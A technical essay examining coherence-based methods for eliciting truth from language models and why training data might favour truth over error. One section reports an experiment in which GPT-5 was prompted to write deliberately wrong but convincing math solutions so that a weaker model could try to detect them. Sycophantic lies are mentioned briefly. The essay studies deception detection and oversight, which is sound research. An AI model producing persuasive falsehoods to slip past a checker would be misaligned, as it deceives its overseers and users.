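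Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers with Gibbs sampling, redrawing one answer at a time. In the long run, the search visits each set of answers in proportion to 2^(βχ), where β controls how strongly each draw favors the more probable answers. If we replace the zeros in the table with tiny probabilities, the search can move between all the pairs. It then spends about 30% of its time on the mayonnaise pair when β = 1 and about 98% when β = 10.

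### Whether the order of the statements matters

The definition of coherence assumes that the total doesn't depend on the order in which the model labels the statements. This holds for any joint probability distribution, since P(A) · P(B given A) equals P(B) · P(A given B). But a language model produces each prediction separately, so its predictions may not agree in this way. A model might give A a probability of 0.6 and then B given A a probability of 0.5, for a product of 0.30. In the other order, it might give B 0.5 and then A given B 0.7, for a product of 0.35. The same labeling would then have a coherence of log₂ 0.30 ≈ −1.74 in the first order and log₂ 0.35 ≈ −1.51 in the second.

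Several experiments have found violations of this kind. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple artificial data whose order carried no information. If a model's predictions are consistent, extending the prompt with data points it generates should not change its next prediction on average. This held for short sequences, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. *CONTESTS* (2024) compared different orders of predicting words within a text and found statistically significant discrepancies in 16 of 18 models on news articles and in all 18 on Wikipedia text.

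How much this matters depends on the size of the discrepancies. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how far a model's predictions fall short of ideal ones that ignore order. With 256 examples of random digits in the prompt, two Qwen2.5 models fell short by 0.01 to 0.04 bits per prediction. On a harder task, continuing sequences of numbers that followed a linear relationship, the smaller model fell short by 0.13 to 0.67 bits.

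Across a hundred labels, losses of this size would add up to between one bit and several dozen bits. Only part of the loss comes from order, and nobody has measured it for labels on factual statements. Still, coherence can probably separate labelings that differ by hundreds of bits, while a difference of one or two bits might depend on the order of the prompt. Chlon and colleagues also prove that averaging a model's predictions over several orders lowers the expected loss whenever the predictions differ.

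### Guarantees that need labeled examples

Qiu and colleagues prove several theorems about accuracy, all of which involve N questions with known correct answers, drawn at random from the full set. Let α(ℓ) be the fraction of all questions that a labeling ℓ gets right, and α_N(ℓ) the fraction it gets right in the sample. Theorem 5.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every labeling satisfies

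|α(ℓ) − α_N(ℓ)| ≤ r(ℓ), where r(ℓ) = √[(−2χ(ℓ) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

(One version of the formula has a minus sign before the last term. The plus sign, which appears in the appendix, must be right, because demanding more confidence can't make a bound tighter.)

The more coherent a labeling is, the more closely its accuracy on the sample reflects its accuracy overall, because few labelings have short descriptions. At most 2^b labelings can be described in b bits or fewer, so when b is small, there is little chance that one of them fits the sample by luck. Under the theorem, a coherent labeling could still be wrong about nearly everything, but its accuracy on the sample would then be low too.

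Proposition 5.4 describes what happens if someone chooses the labeling with the highest value of α_N(ℓ) − r(ℓ), which rewards both accuracy on the sample and coherence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen labeling has an accuracy of at least

1 − √[(−4χ(ℓ*) + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

The guarantee therefore depends on how many bits the model needs to describe the truth. Suppose there are 100 questions and the model gives each true answer a probability of 0.9. Each answer takes −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.152 bits, so the whole true labeling takes about 15.2. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and log₂(1/δ) is about 4.3. The top of the fraction is then

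4 × 15.2 + 2 × 1.44 + 2 × 4.32 ≈ 72.3

| Labeled samples N | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 72 or fewer | none |
| 100 | 15% |
| 500 | 62% |
| 1,800 | 80% |
| 7,200 | 90% |

Although the samples can repeat questions, 72 random draws would cover about half of the 100 questions, and 1,800 would almost certainly cover them all. By the time the guarantee reached 80%, one could read off the correct answers.

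A larger set of questions doesn't help if each true answer still takes 0.152 bits to describe. The guarantee is then vacuous until there are about 61 labeled samples for every 100 questions. The guarantee becomes useful when a few answers make the rest almost certain. If the true answers to 10,000 questions took only 15 bits in all, the same 1,800 samples would guarantee 80% accuracy on the whole set.

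The proposition can also be strengthened. By Theorem 5.2, the accuracy of the chosen labeling is at least its value of α_N − r. That value is at least as high as the truth's, which is 1 − r(ℓ*) because the truth fits every sample. The penalty is therefore r(ℓ*), half of what the proposition subtracts, and the guarantee in the example begins at about 18 samples instead of 72. Neither bound exists without labels, however.

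### What "optimal" means in this theory

Theorem 5.2 works with any prior over labelings, so one can ask which prior gives the best guarantee. Let P be the prior and Q any distribution over labelings. Theorem 5.5 states that when δ is small enough, the chosen labeling has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an accuracy of at least about

E_Q[α(ℓ)] − √[2 log₂(1/δ) / N] − √[2 / (N log₂(1/δ))] · [H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)]

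The first term is the average accuracy of labelings drawn from Q. The last bracket is the average number of bits that such a labeling takes under P. It has two parts: H(Q), the number of bits that even the best code would need, and KL(Q‖P), the extra bits that result from using P instead of Q. (The published formula gives H(Q) the opposite sign, but the identity used in the proof leads to the sign shown here. The choice of P affects only the KL term.)

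The bound is best when the prior P is as close as possible to Q. Qiu and colleagues take Q to be the distribution that the true answers come from, or a version of it concentrated on the most probable answers. They propose using a pretrained model as P because it has already learned from an enormous number of examples.

This is a narrow kind of optimality. The theorem assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the average description length. If that length is 15.2 bits, making log₂(1/δ) just ten times as large requires a failure probability δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. At that δ, the second term alone makes the guarantee vacuous until N passes about 300. Also, a prior that gives the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy need not give the highest accuracy in ordinary cases.

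Qiu and colleagues stress these limits in the revised version. They say their result concerns a worst-case lower bound rather than typical performance, and acknowledge that no experiment has established an advantage in practice. They write that a fair test would give coherence and its competitors equal computing budgets on the same task and compare how well each generalizes. The competitors would include penalties on the uncertainty of individual answers and penalties for straying from a reference model.

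### Dropping the labels

Methods such as ICM maximize coherence with no labeled sample, so neither guarantee applies to them directly. Qiu and colleagues argue that the labels are already present in the pretrained model. Let B be the examples the model has learned from and A a proposed set of answers to new questions. Applying the chain rule in both orders gives

log P(A given B) + log P(B) = log P(A) + log P(B given A)

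The training examples are fixed, so log P(B) is the same for every A, and the answers that are most probable under the pretrained model are those that maximize log P(A) + log P(B given A). The first term is high if the answers have a short description before any training. The second is high if someone who knew only those answers could predict the training examples well. This result is Theorem 5.8, and it is exact if the chain rule holds. Maximizing coherence under a pretrained model therefore balances simplicity against fit to the training data, much as the objective with labeled samples does.

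The two objectives still aren't the same. Conjecture 5.9 proposes that they lead to the same result if one chooses the right number of new questions. This is the only part of the theory that concerns maximizing coherence alone. Qiu and colleagues support it with a heuristic argument that depends on two approximations:

- *Probability stands in for accuracy.* The right-hand side contains the log-probability of the training examples, while the guarantees use the fraction of correct answers. The argument assumes that each error costs roughly the same number of bits, c, so that one quantity can replace the other.
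- *The trade-off has a stable shape.* Description length appears directly in the identity but under a square root in the guarantees. To match the two, the argument assumes a fixed curve relating the description length of the new answers to the best accuracy on the training examples. Accuracy must also improve more slowly as descriptions get longer.

If there are |B| training examples and the new answers take r bits each, the matching number of new questions is

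c² · |B| / 4r

Suppose 1,000 training examples are relevant, they take 0.4 bits each on average, and the model gets 20% of them wrong. Then c is 0.4/0.2 = 2 bits per error. If the new answers take 0.5 bits each, the formula gives 4 × 1,000 / 2 = 2,000 questions. In practice nobody knows how many training examples are relevant. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying different numbers of questions until accuracy peaks, which again requires knowing some correct answers.

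Even a proof of the conjecture would not ensure that the answers are true, because the guarantees assume that the labeled sample is correct, and the text that a language model learns from includes mistakes. If B repeats a misconception, answers that share it may predict B better than true answers do.

Qiu and colleagues consider this danger by asking whether the method could settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They expect most such labelings to conflict with what the model learned in pretraining and therefore score poorly. Their condition for success is that the truth takes fewer bits than the average labeling drawn from the prior.

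That condition is too weak to guarantee that the truth is uniquely preferred. Suppose a model gives one false labeling a probability of 40% and the truth 35%, and divides the remaining 25% equally among 25 other labelings. The truth takes 1.5 bits, well below the average of 2.7, but the false labeling takes only 1.3 and is therefore preferred. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the prior contains enough information to determine a unique best answer.

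The theory also doesn't allow a model to discover facts it has no information about. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) base their own theory in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* on the premise that self-improvement can't create information the model doesn't already have. A coherence search can only make better use of that information, so whether it finds the truth depends on how strongly the prior favors the truth over the alternatives.

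### How strong the prior has to be

We can work out the necessary strength for a simple case. Suppose the labels could follow either the truth or a distractor, such as political leaning, that agrees with the truth on half of the statements. Once the model has worked out which concept the labels follow, it gives each label a probability of 0.80 if they follow the truth and 0.95 if they follow the distractor. Let w_T and w_D be the probabilities it gives to the two concepts before it sees any labels. For n statements, the coherence of each labeling is approximately

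χ(truth) ≈ log₂ w_T + n log₂ 0.80

χ(distractor) ≈ log₂ w_D + n log₂ 0.95

Each label adds log₂(0.95/0.80) ≈ 0.25 bits to the distractor's lead. The truth has the higher coherence only if the prior makes up the difference, which requires

w_T / w_D > (0.95/0.80)^n

| Number of labels | Distractor's lead before the prior | Odds the prior must give to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 bits | 6 to 1 |
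| 50 | 12.4 bits | 5,400 to 1 |
| 100 | 24.8 bits | 3 × 10⁷ to 1 |
| 1,000 | 248 bits | 4 × 10⁷⁴ to 1 |

The prior counts only once, however many statements there are, while the distractor's advantage grows with every label. Even a billion-to-one prior preference for the truth would offset that advantage for only 120 labels. Adding statements helps when witnesses are independent, but it hurts here because each distractor label is easier for the model to predict than the true one. The truth wins at every size only if its labels are at least as predictable as those of any rival.

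### Why mutual predictability nearly ignores the prior

Mutual predictability, the measure used in ICM, makes the condition harder to meet. It scores each label given all the others, so in a large set the other labels outweigh almost any initial preference. With 100 statements, the scores are about 100 × log₂ 0.80 ≈ −32 for the truth and 100 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ −7 for the distractor, and w_T and w_D barely affect them.

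In the example, the truth has the higher joint probability if the prior favors it by more than about 3 × 10⁷ to one. For the truth to have the higher mutual predictability, the prior would have to favor it by about 4 × 10³⁶ to one, because 99 distractor labels shift the odds toward the distractor by more than 120 bits. If the prior favors the truth by a billion to one, the truth has the higher joint probability but the distractor has the higher mutual predictability.

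A theorem about statistical model comparison explains the difference. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) consider leaving out p of n data points and predicting each of them from the remaining n − p. They prove that the joint log-probability equals the sum, over p from 1 to n, of the average score on these predictions. This sum therefore includes predictions made from every number of other data points between 0 and n − 1. Mutual predictability is n times the term for p = 1, where the model sees everything except the label it has to predict.

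The prior has the most influence on predictions the model makes from little or no data, and mutual predictability leaves those predictions out. Fong and Holmes recommend leaving many of them out when comparing statistical models, because otherwise an arbitrary choice of prior can decide the result. A search for true labels needs these predictions, because its prior comes from pretraining and is the main reason to expect the true labels to score best.

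The sauce example shows the same thing with fewer numbers. Suppose only 1% of people use mayonnaise on both foods, and the remaining 99% divide equally among the other four pairs.

| Pair of answers | Share of people | Joint log-probability | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mayonnaise on both, originally | 30% | −1.74 | 0 |
| mustard and ketchup, originally | 17.5% | −2.51 | −2 |
| mayonnaise on both, after the change | 1% | −6.64 | 0 |
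| mustard and ketchup, after the change | 24.75% | −2.01 | −2 |

Someone who uses mayonnaise on one food always uses it on the other, so each answer predicts the other perfectly. Mutual predictability therefore gives the mayonnaise pair of answers the best possible score, even when hardly anyone chooses it. Joint probability favors the pair when it is common but ranks it last when it is rare.

In Gibbs sampling, mutual predictability measures how likely each answer is to stay the same when the sampler redraws it. A rare but self-reinforcing labeling scores well because the sampler seldom leaves it. Joint probability also reflects how often the sampler reaches that labeling.

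Qiu and colleagues argue that the two objectives should usually lead to similar labelings. Once a prompt contains enough labels, adding more barely changes the next prediction, so most terms in the two sums are nearly equal. But the terms for the first few labels can still differ greatly, and most of the prior's influence comes through them. When two labelings follow different concepts, those few terms may determine which labeling scores higher. The argument is more convincing for labelings that follow the same concept and differ on a few statements.

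### Experiments on accuracy

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on grade-school math problems from GSM8K with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran it on 100 samples of 100 problems each. In each of 40 rounds, the model kept a random part of its current answers as examples in the prompt and answered the other problems again. With a quarter of the answers kept, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Stopping each run at its best round would have given 45.9%, but finding that round requires the correct answers.

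These figures are for the problems that the method itself was answering. In later runs, the model used its final answers as examples for 200 new problems that the search had not included, and its accuracy on the new problems rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%.

The results don't show that coherence was the cause. Meta, which developed the model, reports an accuracy of 44.4% on GSM8K with different prompts, so the search may have brought out an ability that a better prompt would also bring out. Shrivastava and colleagues found on other tasks that even randomly labeled examples can close most of a similar gap. A comparison with random or merely well-formatted examples would help separate the two explanations.

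When the model drew new answers using only its current ones as examples, the runs varied more, and some collapsed into a narrow range of answers. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the search was reaching answers with high coherence but low accuracy. They therefore drew half of the new answers from the model's original prompt, which keeps the search closer to its starting point. The theorem about Gibbs sampling doesn't cover this procedure.

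Another experiment shows what excessive coherence can look like. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job, over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. The model wrote of "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming" when asked about photosynthesis. A shared style makes answers easier to predict from each other, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Qiu and colleagues describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked. Two other setups gave results in the same direction, but less consistently.

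They suggest limiting over-optimization by stopping early, using fewer questions or lowering β. But they propose choosing these settings by accuracy, which again requires correct answers.

### Detecting deception with a weak judge

A further experiment tested whether a weak model can use coherence to recognize false answers that it can't check. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to difficult applied math problems and solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model, then scored groups of about five solutions to related problems.

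When the small model scored each solution separately, it gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict each other. They subtracted the sum of the separate log-probabilities from the joint log-probability:

mutual support = log P(all solutions together) − Σᵢ log P(solution i alone)

The honest solutions had higher mutual support. A false argument has to leave out true statements that would expose it, which may make it fit less well with solutions to related problems.

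This is encouraging, but it tests only part of the coherence objective. Rearranging the formula shows that coherence is mutual support plus the sum of the separate log-probabilities. Here the honest solutions had more mutual support, but the deceptive ones had higher separate log-probabilities. Suppose an honest group has mutual support of 30 bits and separate log-probabilities that add up to −1,000, while a deceptive group has 10 and −950. The deceptive group is more coherent, at −940 against −970. The reported comparison doesn't establish which kind of solution had the higher total.

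The deception was also artificial, since a prompt told GPT-5 to write wrong solutions. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the measure would detect deception that arose naturally or through training. They argue that making answers plausible together across many related questions amounts to being truthful. A theory of coherence would need to prove this claim, and the obvious counterexample is a systematic error. If every solution used the same wrong formula, each one could make the others easier to predict.

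### Comparing pretrained and fine-tuned priors

The last experiment compared three kinds of prior from the Qwen3 family: models with only pretraining, models trained further to be helpful chatbots, and models trained to reason about problems with checkable answers. Qiu and colleagues used each prior to score the coherence of eight other models' responses to open-ended research questions. They then checked how closely these scores matched the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots.

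Small priors of all three kinds performed about equally well. As the priors grew, agreement with the ratings improved most for the pretrained models, less for the reasoning models and least for the chatbots. This fits the idea that the best prior is the one closest to the source of the true answers, since training a model to please users could move it away from that source. But eight models is a small sample, and LMArena ratings measure which responses people like, so a prior could match the ratings well by favoring answers that people believe.

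## Why training data might favour truth over error

Methods that rely on a pretrained model's prior can find the truth only if that prior favors it. The training text contains many mistakes, so why the prior would favor the truth needs explaining. The usual explanation is that a question has one true answer and many false ones, so correct answers agree with each other while mistakes tend to differ, as they do among independent witnesses.

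### One truth and many errors

Suppose a model learns from solutions to 1,000 multiplication problems, each with 16 plausible wrong answers. The correct answers all follow from the rules of multiplication, which might take 500 bits to describe. Wrong answers picked at random follow no rule, so the model has to memorize them at log₂ 16 = 4 bits each, or 4,000 bits in total. With 10,000 problems, the errors would take 40,000 bits and the rules of multiplication still only 500. But if every wrong answer comes from adding the two numbers instead of multiplying them, the errors also follow a short rule and take no more bits to describe than the correct answers.

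The same reasoning applies to labelings. Suppose 10% of the texts in the training data label 20 statements correctly, and the other 90% label them at random. A model whose prior matches these frequencies gives the true labeling a probability of about 10% and each other labeling a probability of less than one in a million. The true labeling is therefore the single most probable one, even though most of the texts are unreliable.

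Now suppose that 15% of the texts share a false rule. The labeling that follows from this rule has a probability of about 15%, so it is more probable than the true labeling. In this simple model, the truth is uniquely preferred exactly when more texts follow it than follow any single false rule, regardless of the total amount of error.

So far the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training data. A stronger claim is that training favours the truth even when true and false answers are equally common, because the truth is easier to compress.

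### Training on contradictory solutions

Krestnikov (2026) tested the stronger claim in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training language models from scratch on 5,000 math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so neither was more frequent. The errors were random in one version, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

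For example, the correct simplification of 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives 2x + 5, and equally predictable wrong answers to similar problems.

Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This exaggerates the preference when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among 12 possible errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct answer is 12 times as likely as any single error, even though the model is as likely to give a wrong answer as the correct one.

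Krestnikov avoids this by listing every error that the generating program could have produced and adding up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …]

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 50%. Any model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores 50%, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution wins | Random errors: share against the one error in the data | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Systematic errors: share |
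|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

In the model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution gets 59.0% of the probability against random errors, nine points more than frequency alone would give it. Comparing it with only the error in the training data makes this advantage look three times as large. In smaller models, the full measure shows no preference for the truth, although the pairwise comparison appears to show a strong one.

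Small models assign some probability to answers that never appeared in their training data, so their low shares for correct answers aren't evidence of a preference for errors. In a related test with no errors in the training data, the smallest model gave correct answers a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. Krestnikov also tried a corpus in which each problem came with either a correct or an incorrect solution. The correct share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters, and the preference for correct answers appeared from 12 million parameters.

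When the errors were systematic, however, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, so the models did not favour the truth at any size. The share fell below 50% largely because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. Among solutions of equal length, it was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Frequency then determined which solution the models favored. The smallest model favored the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. These pairwise figures aren't inflated, because each problem had only one false solution. By contrast, when there were four random errors for every correct solution, the largest model gave the correct one a share of 36.1%, well above the 20% expected from frequency alone.

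Krestnikov found a similar pattern in ordinary prose by altering Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for example, "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46–49% of pairs.

The pairwise comparison is a misleading measure of what training adds, but it is close to what unique preference requires. A search for the best labeling compares the truth with each rival separately, so the truth is easier to find when errors are divided among many rivals. It can then be the most probable single answer without having more than half the probability. This may be why models trained with random errors also solved more new problems than models trained with systematic errors (52.8% against 35.5% at the largest size).

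### Whether compression is the cause

Two of Krestnikov's experiments tried to show that the models favored correct solutions because errors took more bits to describe. Both failed.

In the first, each type of problem had several false rules, and one was chosen at random for each problem. With N rules, specifying the choice takes log₂ N bits per problem, so the errors take more bits to encode as N grows. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%. This jump was the main evidence in the first version of the paper. But the correct solution's share of the probability, measured against all possible errors together, barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten rules it was 38.7%. Pairwise success rose because the model split the probability it gave to errors between two of them instead of giving it all to one.

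The second experiment used one false rule at a time but made it longer. The rule multiplied two numbers a and b, then added an offset from a table with L entries:

a · b + T[|a| mod L]

If L = 4 and the table is (2, 5, 1, 7), the rule gives 6 × 8 = 49, because 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and the entry for 2 is 1. A longer table takes more bits to describe, so the preference for correct answers should grow with L.

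| Entries in the table | Share against the one error in the data | Share against all the errors the table allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

These figures are for models with 86 million parameters. The share rises only when the comparison leaves out errors that the table could have produced for other problems. A model that hasn't memorized the table spreads its probability over those errors, so it gives less probability to the error in the data. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the description length of the errors, and now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments.

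The first row is an exception to the results for systematic errors. With one entry, the rule adds the same offset every time, so the error is completely consistent. Yet the correct answer had a share above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. Unlike the other systematic errors, this one affected only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Perhaps the correct steps around it made the error less probable, but Krestnikov has no measurements that explain the result.

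A third experiment varied how predictable the errors were. Every version except the single rule used the same list of about 17 possible errors per problem to calculate the share. The versions differed in how the one error in the training data was chosen. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and were tested on problems they had not seen before.

| How the training data selected each error | Correct answer's share |
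|---|---|
| at random | 54.5–56.8% |
| by a calculation that the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| by the last digits of two or three numbers (two smaller sizes only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| by the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| one false rule throughout | 49.3–50.7% |

When the models could learn which error to expect, the correct answer lost its advantage. At 474 million parameters, its share fell from about 55% to about 43%.

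However, the correct answer still beat the selected error by 65% to 35% when only those two were compared. The two figures imply that the correct answer had roughly 43% of the probability, the selected error 24%, and all other errors 33%. The decline could therefore reflect greater uncertainty about the correct answer rather than a preference for the false system. The versions also used different problems, which might have been harder or easier to learn.

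These experiments used small models and artificial errors. They support the counting argument when errors are unpredictable, but the advantage was modest and usually disappeared when the errors followed a rule.

### How a truth feature could arise

A model could assign high probability to the right answer to each question without representing truth in general. For a method like CCS to work, the model also needs a feature shared by true statements on different subjects. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that such a feature develops because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text calls the moon landing a hoax, its next claim is more likely to be false. A model that tracks a text's accuracy can therefore predict the rest of it better.

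The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these annotations record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count as "false". The result is therefore only indirect support for the assumption.

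The rest of their argument uses an artificial language. Each text has four parts: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′, for example "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. If the text instead begins "capital of France, Rome", the second attribute is almost certainly random too, so a good predictor should be much less confident that it will be "British".

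When there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the text is accurate saves an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits in predicting y′. This is one bit when half the texts are accurate, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. It would be zero if every text were accurate, because there would be nothing to keep track of.

In their simplest network, truth becomes readable in three steps:

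1. From the subject "capital of France", the network retrieves the attribute it has memorized, "Paris".
2. It combines this with the attribute in the text, with the opposite sign. If the two match, they cancel, so the activation vector is shorter for a true statement than for a false one.
3. A normalization step, standard in language models, rescales every vector to the same length. This enlarges whatever remains in the shorter vectors, which makes the network more confident about the next attribute and lets a linear probe separate true from false.

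Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the third step is necessary in this network. Swapping the attributes of two true pairs, France–Paris and Italy–Rome, gives two false ones. Before normalization, each vector is the sum of a subject part and an attribute part, so the two true vectors add up to the same total as the two false ones. No flat boundary can then separate the true vectors from the false ones. They also prove that three steps of training are enough to produce nearly the required structure in a simplified version of the network.

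In experiments with a network that learned all its parameters, training had two phases. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the network memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches and gave them high probabilities even after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe suddenly became able to separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the network became less confident after false statements. This separation appeared later when ρ was 0.999, and never when ρ was 1.

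Small networks trained on English sentences followed the same course, but they learned only one kind of fact at a time, such as where people work. So these experiments don't show that the feature would carry over from one kind of fact to another.

Larger models showed some of the predicted behavior. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after true sentences as after two false ones. After false sentences, shifting its activations toward the average for true sentences tended to raise the correct answer's probability. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies from throughout its training, memorization and the truth feature developed more gradually and during overlapping periods. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalization created the feature in Pythia, so the large model probably uses another mechanism.

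The network learns to represent agreement with the most frequent answer. In the artificial language, this answer is always the true one because the errors are random. If the false texts followed a second rule and were as common as the true ones, a network would still benefit from tracking which rule a text followed. But nothing in the data would show which rule was true, so the feature would have the same ambiguity as the truth and its flip.

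Later training can also change how a model represents truth. Ying and colleagues found that a model represented sycophantic lies more like other kinds of falsehood when it had only been pretrained. Training it further as a chatbot seems to have made these representations less alike.

### The earlier persona hypothesis

The co-occurrence account grew out of *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that truthful sources of text resemble each other, for example in their formal style. A model can then group them into a truthful "persona" and apply it to subjects it hasn't seen a particular source write about.

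Fine-tuning the model Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, as judged by another model. Fine-tuning it on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Since the two sets of questions shared no facts, the training must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge of particular facts.

Joshi and colleagues then trained small models on arithmetic from several invented sources, with a true and a false meaning for each operation. When the data included a recognizable group of sources that were truthful about nearly everything, the model predicted that a new source that was truthful about three operations would be truthful about a fourth. The model did not generalize in this way when each source was truthful about different operations, even though the data contained true answers for every operation.

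Such groups might share a style instead of a concern for accuracy. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that when training texts conflict, models learn faster from formal ones with fewer spelling errors. They traced this preference to how often such features accompany the majority view in the data, and could create or remove preferences by changing that frequency. A truth feature can also arise without these cues, as it did with Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language, which has no differences in style. Both accounts depend on true answers being more common than any particular error.

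### Popular misconceptions as systematic errors

Popular misconceptions can violate this condition because many people make the same mistake. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions about such misconceptions. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. We would expect this if models learn misconceptions from text and larger models learn them better. Those models are now old, and the later experiments with ICM show that models can do far better on TruthfulQA with suitable examples or training.

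Misconceptions are also a problem for the co-occurrence account. Someone who believes that frogs are reptiles is probably right about most other things, so the claim will often appear among true statements. A feature that tracks the accuracy of the surrounding text would classify the claim as true. The account works better for conspiracy theories, whose false claims tend to appear together.

More recent models still share many errors. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, combined 125 answers per question from five models and found no voting method that consistently beat a single answer. On a set of math problems, when more than one model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, far more often than if their errors were independent.

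Common misconceptions in the training data may explain part of this, but the models also agreed when there was no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Models can therefore make the same error even if it never appeared in their training text.

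A model may also switch between following the truth and following what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models saved at different points in pretraining. The prompts contained obvious claims with correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labeled false. These labels fit both "say what is true" and "say what sounds true". The test claims were misconceptions or surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, so the two rules gave different answers.

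Performance rose and fell repeatedly during pretraining, although the same models were stable on ordinary benchmarks. In the full set of tests, which also covered arithmetic and other tasks, larger models followed the deeper rule more often but still switched. Two copies of one model saved at different times can therefore extend the same correct labels differently, one following the truth and the other popular belief.
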